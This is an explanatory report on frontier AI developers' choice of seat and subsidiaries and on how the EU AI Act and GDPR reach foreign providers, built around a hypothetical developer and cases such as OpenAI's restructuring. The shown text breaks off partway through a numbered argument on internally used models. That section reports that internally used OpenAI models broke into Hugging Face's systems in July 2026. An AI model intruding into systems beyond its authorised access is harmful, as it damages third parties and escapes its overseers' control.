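# Where frontier AI developers incorporate and when they comply with the laws of the countries they serve

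## What choices does an AI developer face when its users live in many countries?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Each usually has one legal home, a few offices and data centres, and users in most of the world, since a person in Seoul can use a model that runs on a server in Texas. Laws on AI, privacy and copyright differ from place to place, and many cover foreign companies.

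An AI developer with users in many countries makes at least four choices about where it operates and when it complies with local law. It chooses a seat, the country or state under whose law the parent company incorporates, but this choice alone doesn't settle which rules the company must follow. It chooses where to put its staff, its training runs and the servers that answer users, which can all be in different places. It chooses which countries to serve. For each of those countries, it also chooses when to meet the local rules in full, which might be before launch, on the legal deadline, or late and at some risk.

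### One developer and its laws

Halden, a hypothetical developer, is incorporated in Delaware, trains its models in a Texas data centre, has a subsidiary with an office in Dublin, and has users in the EU, South Korea and Brazil.

The Delaware seat mostly determines how the company governs itself: what directors owe to shareholders, how votes work, who can sue the board. Delaware corporate law has very little to do with what Halden's model may say to a user. But the seat also makes Halden an American company for the purposes of some federal statutes. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, for instance, bans the bribery of foreign officials by businesses organised under US law, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains, so it would cover a bribe that Halden paid in Brasília. (It also covers businesses with their principal place of business in the United States.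 Reincorporating in another country would not be enough to escape it.)

Training in Texas subjects Halden to the state's laws on land, electricity and employment, and to US copyright law for the books and web pages it copies there. Halden could move its training elsewhere without changing the rest of its business. A pending bill in Brazil would make developers pay for copyrighted works that they use to train commercial AI systems, and the technology industry has warned that the rule could push training offshore, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn*. The industry has an obvious interest in saying so, but the warning makes sense only if a company can train outside Brazil and still do business there.

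The Dublin office is an establishment, meaning a subsidiary, office or other stable presence in a country, whether or not the parent company has its seat there. It makes Halden subject to Irish employment, company and tax law and ties it more closely to EU privacy law, though how closely can depend on which office does what. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) describes a case from just before the EU's current privacy law took effect. Facebook had been managing the data of 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish office, an arrangement it had chosen for Ireland's low corporate tax. It then changed its terms so that its US headquarters, under less strict privacy law, would handle that data, without moving its seat, closing its Irish office or changing the service.

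A developer may also have to follow a country's laws because it has users there. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, whether they are inside or outside the EU, according to *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The AI Act would therefore still apply to Halden if it closed its Dublin office. South Korea's AI Basic Act likewise covers AI systems outside the country if they affect Korean users or markets, according to the law firm Cooley's note *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

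Brazil has no general AI statute yet. Its AI bill was still before the Chamber of Deputies in November 2026, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). But Halden is subject to some Brazilian rules, because the country's general data-protection law covers services offered to people there. The data-protection authority and sector regulators have also been extending their own rules to AI, as TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) reports.

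Halden can also choose when to launch in each country. It might launch in Korea at once and delay its European release until the paperwork is ready. The launch date can also affect how long Halden has to comply, since the AI Act gives more time to models that were already on the market when its duties began. In practice, Halden may find it hard to keep the markets separate. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act*, a briefing for AI companies, points out that some compliance measures have to be built into the model itself, and that serving a different model in each region often takes too much computing power. A decision Halden makes for Europe may therefore change what users in Korea and Brazil get.

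### What ties a company to a law

In law, a connecting factor is a fact that ties a company to a particular law. Halden's seat, the place where it trains its models, its Dublin office and the location of its users are all connecting factors. Each law specifies which connecting factors count, so more than one country's law can apply to Halden.

International law sets only a loose limit on which factors a country may use. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, a state needs a "genuine connection" to whatever it wants to regulate, and the accepted grounds include territory, nationality and effects. Texas and Ireland can point to things that happen on their territory. The United States can point to Halden's nationality. Korea can point to effects, meaning that conduct abroad has substantial consequences inside the country; many states already apply their competition laws to foreign cartels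 on this ground. (The other accepted grounds cover matters such as terrorism, espionage and piracy, and matter less here.)

Two laws on the same subject can use different factors to determine whether they apply. The US federal ban on securities fraud applies when the purchase or sale takes place in the United States, wherever the fraudulent conduct occurred, while California's securities fraud statute applies to fraudulent conduct in California, wherever the sale took place. So a company can be subject to both laws, or to only one, for what looks like the same wrong.

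Customary international law also does not rank countries' claims to regulate. If the EU, Korea and the United States all have a genuine connection to Halden's model, all three may regulate it, and none has to defer to the others. The firmer limits tend to be ones that countries impose on themselves. American courts, for example, presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise.

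### Making rules and enforcing them

All of this concerns the power to make rules for a company, or in legal terms jurisdiction to prescribe. The power to enforce is a different thing: a country's ability to compel compliance with its laws or to punish noncompliance, as American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) defines it. (Courts have a further power, to apply the law to a particular case.)

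A state's power to make rules reaches further than its power to enforce them. A parliament can write a rule about foreign companies without acting abroad, and few international lawyers dispute that states have broad authority to do so, as *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (2024) observes. Enforcement means seizing money, searching premises, blocking a service or arresting someone, and one state's officials may not do those things on another state's territory without its consent. So a regulator needs something within its own borders to act on, or help from a foreign government or court. This limit affects even the United States, whose criminal law covers many acts abroad but faces many obstacles to enforcement there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016).

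Suppose regulators in Brazil and the EU both fined Halden. In Brazil, the company has users but no staff, office or bank account. The Brazilian regulator's best option might be to threaten the service itself, which would work only if Halden wants to keep operating there. In the EU, Halden has a subsidiary with employees, contracts and money. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Collecting the fine may still depend on what assets Halden keeps in Europe.

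Legislators often respond to this gap by requiring foreign companies to appoint a local representative for the regulator to deal with. The AI Act requires this of providers from outside the EU. Korea requires it of larger foreign companies without a local office. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, lists a million average daily users in Korea as one of the thresholds.

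### Regulatory arbitrage and lawbreaking

Because a company can make these decisions separately, it can look for the combination that burdens it least. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that lighter rules apply while the activity stays much the same. The legal scholar Victor Fleischer describes it as exploiting a gap between the economics of a deal and its legal treatment (abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer*, 2010). Pollman repeats his example of a company whose underlying business is the same whether it incorporates in Delaware or Bermuda. Delaware would otherwise be the better choice, but the company incorporates in Bermuda to save tax.

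Arbitrage can work between countries, as in the Bermuda case, or between legal categories. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives an example of the second kind from farming. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that did not count as "genetically modified".

Neither manoeuvre breaks the law, and that is the difference from evasion. Three things that Halden might do show where the line runs:

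- It moves responsibility for its Brazilian users' data from Dublin to its US headquarters, so that a less strict privacy law applies. The users notice nothing. This is arbitrage.
- It serves EU users but never publishes the summary of training content that the AI Act requires. This is a breach, and it remains one even if no regulator ever manages to collect a fine.
- It blocks EU users altogether. This is neither. Halden has given up the customers along with the rules, so the activity has not stayed the same.

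A company can comply with the letter of a law while acting against its intent. Yew and colleagues call this "avoision" when it saves the company money. They argue that the AI Act encourages avoision because compliance is expensive enough to make companies look for a way around it, and the fines are high enough to keep them within the letter of the law. When they wrote, there was little documented avoision of the Act and they relied largely on precedents from other fields, so their argument is mostly a prediction about how companies will respond to these incentives.

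Pollman argues that a company has less room for arbitrage where a law comes bundled with other laws, or with things the company needs, such as investors and skilled staff. Halden, for example, may like another country's AI rules but not want its courts or labour market.

### What the AI Act requires

Two EU laws matter most for a developer in Halden's position. The first is the AI Act, which has a chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, those that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into many products. The chapter's duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, whether through an app, a download or a connection for other companies' software.

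Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, every GPAI provider must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it and the results of its evaluation, and supply this on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI providers;
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act;
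- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting the notices by which rights holders reserve their works;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. If a model crosses the threshold, its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model should not be classified as a systemic-risk model. Frontier developers' main models will probably fall in this class.

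For these models, the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* adds further duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, such as serious harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights;
- track, document and report serious incidents;
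- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Providers can show that they meet all these duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice or by persuading the Commission that another method is adequate.

Some of this is paperwork that Halden could finish after training. But the copyright policy affects which works go into the training data, which Halden gathers long before any European sees the model. If the model is stored in the Texas data centre, the EU's cybersecurity duty even governs how well Halden protects that building. European officials cannot inspect it without American consent.

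### Why training engages the GDPR

The second law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which governs the processing of personal data whether or not AI is involved. It defines both terms broadly. Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable living person, and processing includes collecting, storing and using it. Text from the web is full of names, biographies, photo captions and forum posts, so a developer that collects and trains on it is processing personal data, even if the text was already public.

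Where the GDPR applies, the developer needs a legal ground to use personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that people's rights do not override. It must also tell people what it does with their data and respect their rights to see, correct or erase it. Those rights are hard to apply to a trained model, which has no separate entry for each person that an engineer could look up and delete. Whether the GDPR covers Halden's training in Texas depends on what the Dublin office does and on whether Halden offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour.

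## What decides where frontier developers incorporate and base their work?

Halden is incorporated in Delaware, does its work in other states and has a subsidiary in Dublin. Several American frontier developers have chosen similar arrangements. Of the eight developers in the table, five have American parent companies, and four of those parents are incorporated in Delaware.

| Developer | Seat of the parent | Legal form | Main sites |
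| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Delaware | Nonprofit foundation that controls a public benefit corporation | San Francisco |
| Anthropic | Delaware | Public benefit corporation | San Francisco |
| Google DeepMind | Delaware (Alphabet) | Part of Google, whose parent is an ordinary listed corporation | London; Mountain View, California |
| Meta | Delaware | Ordinary listed corporation | Menlo Park, California |
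| xAI | Texas (SpaceX) | Part of an ordinary corporation | Starbase, Texas (SpaceX head office); data centres in Tennessee |
| Mistral | France | Simplified joint-stock company | Paris |
| DeepSeek | China | Limited company | Hangzhou; Beijing |
| Moonshot | China | Limited company | Beijing |

The OpenAI row follows the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company. The Anthropic and xAI rows follow two filings for share sales, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026). SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. The other five rows give the companies' long-standing public particulars and don't rest on 2026 filings. (Moonshot's row describes its Chinese operating company. A private company like this can have a holding company abroad.)

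The simplest explanation for most of the table is that founders incorporate in the country where they already work. Mistral's founders were in Paris, DeepSeek's in Hangzhou and DeepMind's in London. Much of DeepMind's work stayed in London after Google, an American company, bought it in 2014. This explanation is an inference from the pattern, and it has exceptions, such as Manus, a start-up that moved from China to Singapore.

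### Stated and inferred reasons

Companies talk openly about their need for capital, but that need explains their legal form better than where they are based. OpenAI added a capped-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for research, as it told the Court of Rome in a case described below (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since called a public share sale the "most likely path", given how much capital the company needs.

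A company can raise money in a country without incorporating there. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) offered shares in a Texas corporation to small investors in seven European countries, and the sale also extended to Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Lawyers often say that American venture investors prefer Delaware companies because the investors know Delaware law. That is plausible for a start-up's first funding rounds, when it has little bargaining power.

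OpenAI gives access to talent as its reason for being based in California. Its agreement with the state says that it grew "in large part because California is its home", with access to talent and ideas. OpenAI signed the agreement when it needed California not to oppose its restructuring, so it had a motive to flatter the state. Still, it has kept its headquarters in California while being incorporated in Delaware, which suggests that it chose the two places for different reasons.

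The location of computing power determines where models run, but has little to do with where a developer is incorporated or headquartered. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). It rents capacity at SpaceX's Colossus and Colossus II data centres for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to a passage of SpaceX's filing quoted in cachecow's discussion thread *SpaceX S-1*. Anthropic is a Delaware company with offices in San Francisco, but it runs models at these data centres in Tennessee, on machines owned by a Texas competitor.

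The wish to win government customers may also influence where developers incorporate, though this is mostly inferred. Foreign ownership complicates defence and classified work, so a developer that wants such contracts has reason to keep an American parent. SpaceX built its business partly on government contracts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026), while xAI had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue. xAI therefore most likely merged with SpaceX for money and gained a Texan parent as a by-product.

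Tax explains where developers place their subsidiaries better than where they incorporate their parent companies. California taxes business done in the state wherever the company is incorporated, and OpenAI, a Delaware company, promised the state "material local and state tax revenue" in its agreement.

AI regulation is the weakest reason for choosing where to incorporate a parent company, since a company that moved from Delaware to Singapore would keep the same duties under the EU's and Korea's AI laws. Regulation could still influence where a developer trains its models or sets up a subsidiary.

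### What company law decides

American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, even if the company has no office there. For a frontier developer, this law determines how far directors may put safety ahead of profit and who can object.

A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's stated benefit is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

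The duty leaves directors a lot of discretion, and few people can enforce it. Under Delaware's statute, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and they need 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Someone harmed by an AI model could not rely on this duty. The company also writes its own purpose and can amend it. Anthropic's 2021 certificate referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions referred instead to humanity's long-term benefit, according to documents quoted by Willison (2026).

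Public benefit corporation status mainly protects directors who want to spend money on safety from shareholders who object, and does much less to make other directors spend it.

Anthropic has therefore added controls of its own through special classes of shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. But once the company goes public, its seven co-founders will control a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to take over only once enough founders have left.

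Nevada and Texas also allow benefit corporations and shares with extra votes, so founders can keep control in any of the three states. The states differ more in how easily other shareholders can challenge what directors and controlling owners do:

- Delaware has a specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, and a large body of past decisions. Its judges have been strict about deals in which a controlling shareholder has a personal interest, though the legislature relaxed the rules in 2025.
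- Nevada's default rule makes directors personally liable for a breach of duty only if it involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law.
- Texas opened its own business court in 2024. Since 2025 it has let listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3 percent of the shares before they can sue on the company's behalf.

Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, has been unusually open about this choice. He moved SpaceX's legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge cancelled his Tesla pay package, and publicly urged other companies to leave too. (Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025.) SpaceX's filing put his share of the votes after its share sale at about 82.4 percent. A shareholder with that much control benefits greatly from a law that makes it harder for minority shareholders to sue.

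### OpenAI's recapitalisation

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring is the best documented case of the place of incorporation constraining a frontier developer, though the constraint came more from charity law than from ordinary company law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's mission is to benefit "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The attorney general could therefore defend OpenAI's mission, which only shareholders can do for a public benefit corporation.

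California had authority over OpenAI regardless of where it was incorporated, because the state's attorney general supervises charitable assets held by out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. Reincorporating in Nevada would not have ended that authority as long as OpenAI's assets and work stayed in California.

OpenAI originally proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the plan. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) replied in May that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". By then the company had dropped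 that plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control.

The Delaware Department of Justice credits this reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The department is describing its own success, and OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit from Musk over the restructuring. But the department's account is believable, because OpenAI gave up something it had wanted when either state could have taken it to court.

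Under the final plan, the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC and remained under the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation (Fortune, 2025). The foundation received a stake of about 26 percent in the company, worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, not through the size of this stake.

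Both states agreed not to object, on largely the same conditions:

- The foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.
- The PBC has the same mission as the foundation.
- On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit. Its chair may not sit on the PBC's board.
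- Within a year, the foundation must have at least two directors, including that chair, who stay off the PBC's board.

The third condition requires OpenAI's directors to ignore profit when they make safety decisions. This goes well beyond ordinary Delaware PBC law, under which directors normally balance profit against other interests.

California added conditions on where OpenAI is based. OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both the foundation and the PBC in the state. The foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a move of either headquarters, a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a weakening of the Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review these transactions at the foundation's expense, and a San Francisco court hears disputes.

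The promise to stay has limits. It is subject to the boards' duties under Delaware law, and California would have three weeks after notice of a move to respond, but no express right to veto it. The foundation also keeps control only while it holds the Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up.

Both states also had reasons to want a deal. California's agreement mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year for the state's economy. The Delaware Office of the Governor celebrated the state's status as OpenAI's lasting "corporate home" in *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025).

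Critics doubted from the start that the foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). A year later, an advocacy site's *OpenAI Report Card* counted two directors out of 11 who sat only on the foundation's board. The second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Two finance executives appointed in July joined both boards.

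That is the minimum the agreements require, so nine people must oversee, as foundation directors, a company they also run as PBC directors. The agreements do preserve the nonprofit's formal control, which OpenAI had planned to end, and OpenAI has said it will keep the structure after a public share sale, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic*.

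A developer can avoid this kind of review by never becoming a charity. Anthropic has been a PBC since 2021, so when it prepared to list its shares, it had no charitable parent whose assets an attorney general could protect.

### Why American developers open Irish subsidiaries

European privacy law gives American developers a reason to establish themselves in an EU member state. Without an establishment in the EU, a company can face a separate GDPR investigation in every member state where it has users. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, if a company has its main or only EU establishment in one member state, that state's privacy authority leads on cross-border data processing and coordinates with the other authorities.

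Ireland is the usual choice for a European base. PPC Land, a trade publication, attributes the Dublin headquarters of Meta, Google, Apple, LinkedIn and TikTok to Ireland's corporate tax, though this is an outsider's account of their motives. Being based there also made the Irish Data Protection Commission their lead regulator. For a developer arriving later, a single regulator with long experience of American technology companies may itself be a reason to choose Ireland.

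A developer with a registered address in Dublin may not qualify for the one-stop shop if it decides in San Francisco why and how to process personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in a 2024 opinion that a company's central administration in the EU counts as its main establishment only if it makes those decisions. If they are made outside the EU, the company has no main establishment there and the one-stop shop doesn't apply, as Zallone (2026) explains in *L'Europa val bene una birra*.

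OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with no EU establishment. It formed OpenAI Ireland on 24 March 2023, four days after a ChatGPT data breach. On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, nevertheless temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. The Garante suspended the ban in April, subject to conditions, and opened penalty proceedings in January 2024.

On 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI Ireland as OpenAI's EU establishment. New terms of use made the subsidiary the provider of ChatGPT for users in the European Economic Area from the same day. The Garante nevertheless continued its case, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis and had no system for checking users'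 ages.

OpenAI challenged the decision, and on 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled it in full. The court accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened the case, but held that it should have passed the file to Ireland once the Irish authority recognised the subsidiary. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if nobody has made a final decision.

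The Garante had argued that this rule covered only continuing infringements, and that the infringements it punished had ended before February 2024. The court answered that the opinion describes such cases as "mainly" about continuing infringements, which implies that they can also involve ones that have ended. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that other national authorities had already sent their files to Ireland.

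The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape*, an analysis published by the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble, argues that it may be unable to, because its jurisdiction comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which did not exist when the company launched ChatGPT. If that is right, no authority can punish any completed infringements.

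The 2019 opinion gives some support to ADVANT Nctm, since it says that the transferred case will continue before the new authority. But the opinion is non-binding guidance, and *Establish, Then Escape* suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the matter. The outcome also matters for DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment and is under investigation by about a dozen European authorities. Under the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could open a subsidiary, have it recognised a month before the first fine, and take all of those cases away from the authorities that began them.

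The ruling makes the date of recognition as important to developers as the choice of country. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Europe's response to ChatGPT's launch had produced only one enforcement decision, which the court annulled. The AI Act does not let providers of general-purpose models choose their regulator in this way, because the AI Office supervises them whether they have a subsidiary in Dublin, in Paris or nowhere in the EU.

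## Which laws apply to a developer based abroad?

A foreign developer usually comes under a country's AI law by supplying something there, and where it is based hardly matters. Copyright is the main exception, since it depends more on where a company trains its models. Use by an EU resident does not by itself bring a foreign developer under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, although people sometimes claim that it does. The claim is closer to the truth for the Act's rules on products that developers build from those models.

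### How the AI Act covers foreign companies

The Act has separate rules for models and AI systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a working product that contains a model, such as a chatbot with its interface, memory and tools. Halden makes both, so it can have duties under both sets of rules, which apply under different conditions.

Under Article 2, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act applies to a foreign company that does any of the following:

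- It places a general-purpose model on the EU market.
- It places an AI system on the EU market, or puts one into service there. Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use in the EU, or starting to use one's own system there.
- It provides or deploys an AI system elsewhere, and the system's output "is used in the Union". A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, other than for private purposes.

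A developer has the duties on documentation, copyright, training summaries and systemic risk only if it places a model on the EU market. The output rule covers systems and doesn't mention models. Suppose an insurer in Seoul has Halden's chatbot assess a claim, then emails the assessment to its branch in Munich. The insurer may have duties as a deployer, and Halden may have some as the chatbot's provider, but the email does not place Halden's model on the EU market.

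The reach of the output rule is unclear. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) points to a mismatch between the article, which covers output that "is used" in the EU, and a recital (a paragraph of the Act's explanatory preamble), which refers to output "intended to be used" there. The final Act kept both wordings. Read literally, the article would make Halden answerable for output that a customer forwarded to Munich without Halden's knowledge, while the recital's wording would not.

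This has little practical effect yet. The heaviest duties on AI systems concern high-risk uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and an EU amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Some lighter duties, such as telling people they are talking to an AI, have applied since August 2026. The Omnibus did not change the grounds on which the Act covers foreign companies.

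### What counts as placing a model on the market

Under the Act's definition, a developer places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity". The supply can be free of charge, so a free chatbot counts. Most hard cases are about whether the model was supplied on the EU market at all.

The main guide to the definition is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. That enforcement has begun, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

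In the guidelines, the European Commission (2025) lists ways in which a developer can place a model on the market. It can offer the model for the first time in the EU through:

- an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model;
- a cloud service or a software library;
- a public repository for download;
- a physical copy, or a copy on a customer's own machines;
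- a chatbot on a website or a mobile app.

The list also includes some models that a company uses only for its own internal processes, which is more controversial.

None of these examples requires anyone in Europe to have used the model. A developer's duties begin when the model becomes available, so the claim about "any use" is wrong in this respect too. Halden would have these duties on launch day, before its first European customer signed up.

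Under the guidelines, if Halden uploads a model to a repository that another company hosts, the provider is Halden rather than the host.

### The authorised representative

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before it places a general-purpose AI model on the market there (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). Friedl (2025) notes that the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the EU's rules on medical devices also use such representatives.

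The representative must check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation, keep a copy for ten years and cooperate with the AI Office. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

Halden probably doesn't satisfy this duty just by having a Dublin subsidiary, since the provider is normally the Delaware parent, which developed and markets the model. But the parent can give the subsidiary the mandate. A developer with no European office has to find an outside firm, and some firms may hesitate to vouch for a frontier model they can't examine themselves.

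Under *Article 54*, a provider needs no representative if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on its use. The European Commission adds that the licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution "without monetisation". This exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

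That limit does not exclude every leading model. A common estimate of training compute, in operations, is six times the number of parameters active at each step times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. For DeepSeek-V3, the base of the company's well-known R1 model, DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A developer could therefore publish a very capable open model without needing a representative in Europe, unless the Commission designated the model individually.

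### Three ways a model can get into Europe

Suppose Halden tried to avoid the Act by closing its Dublin office, turning away European customers and blocking European internet addresses. People in the EU might still end up using its model.

**Access through a VPN.** A student in Lyon might open an account through a virtual private network that makes her appear to be in Canada. None of the Commission's examples covers this. The nearest authority is the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, which the guidelines adopt as an aid to interpretation. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes a passage saying that supply counts only if the product is intended for end use on the EU market. Similarly, the EU's rules on online sales of goods count an offer only if the seller directs it at customers in the EU. It isn't enough that those customers can open the website.

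On that reasoning, the student does not bring Halden under the model duties, because Halden tried to keep her out. The argument weakens if the blocking is a formality, for instance if Halden advertises in French and bills customers in euros. Halden's position is also weaker under the output rule for systems, because the student does use the chatbot's output in Lyon. Halden would have to rely on the recital's narrower wording.

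Neither rule depends on her residence. If she travelled to New York and used the chatbot only there, Halden would have supplied it in New York.

Halden releases an open model by putting its weights on an American repository that anyone in the world can download from. This case is much easier, because the Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as a way of placing it on the market. People in the EU can download the model, so it is placed on the EU market wherever the server is.

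Halden licenses its model to a Canadian company, which builds it into a translation app and sells the app in Germany. Under the guidelines, the model reaches the EU market when the app does, and Halden is the model's provider even though it has dealt only with a Canadian customer. The Canadian company is responsible for the app as an AI system.

Halden can avoid this by excluding distribution and use on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. If the Canadian company sells the app in Germany anyway, that company becomes the model's provider. A partial exclusion probably isn't enough. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, withholds rights to the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, but lets people there use products that contain them. Those terms would allow a product built in Canada to be sold in Germany.

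The Commission's treatment of downstream products doesn't fit well with the Act's definitions. To be a provider, a company must both develop a model (or have it developed) and place it on the market. In the first version of the Canadian case, Halden developed the model but someone else took it to Germany. In the second, the Canadian company took it there but didn't develop it. The Commission says it takes this approach because every general-purpose model used in the EU should comply with the Act. That aim is sensible, but a court could find that the Act's text doesn't cover these cases.

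The Canadian company could also become a provider by changing the model substantially. As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a change substantial if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If Halden trained its model with 6 × 10^25 operations, the Canadian company would have to use more than 2 × 10^25, and very few companies would use that much. If it can't find out or estimate how much compute Halden used, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25. If it passes the threshold, it would have to document only its own changes, but it would also take on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

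### Models that never leave the company

Frontier developers use their best models internally before anyone else can. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, as Pistillo notes, and a company may never release some models. Whether the Act covers models in internal use became a more pressing question in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's report on the incident attributed the largest confirmed role to a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

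The case against coverage starts from the wording of Article 2. A company comes under the Act by placing a *model* on the market. The term "putting into service", which includes a company's own use, applies only to *systems*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. On a plain reading, a model that nobody outside the company can use has not been placed on the market.

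Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out the best argument on the other side. It goes in steps:

1. A model that does useful work inside a company is nearly always part of a system. A coding agent, for instance, needs access to the company's code and permission to run programs.
2. A company that starts using its own system in the EU has put it into service there.
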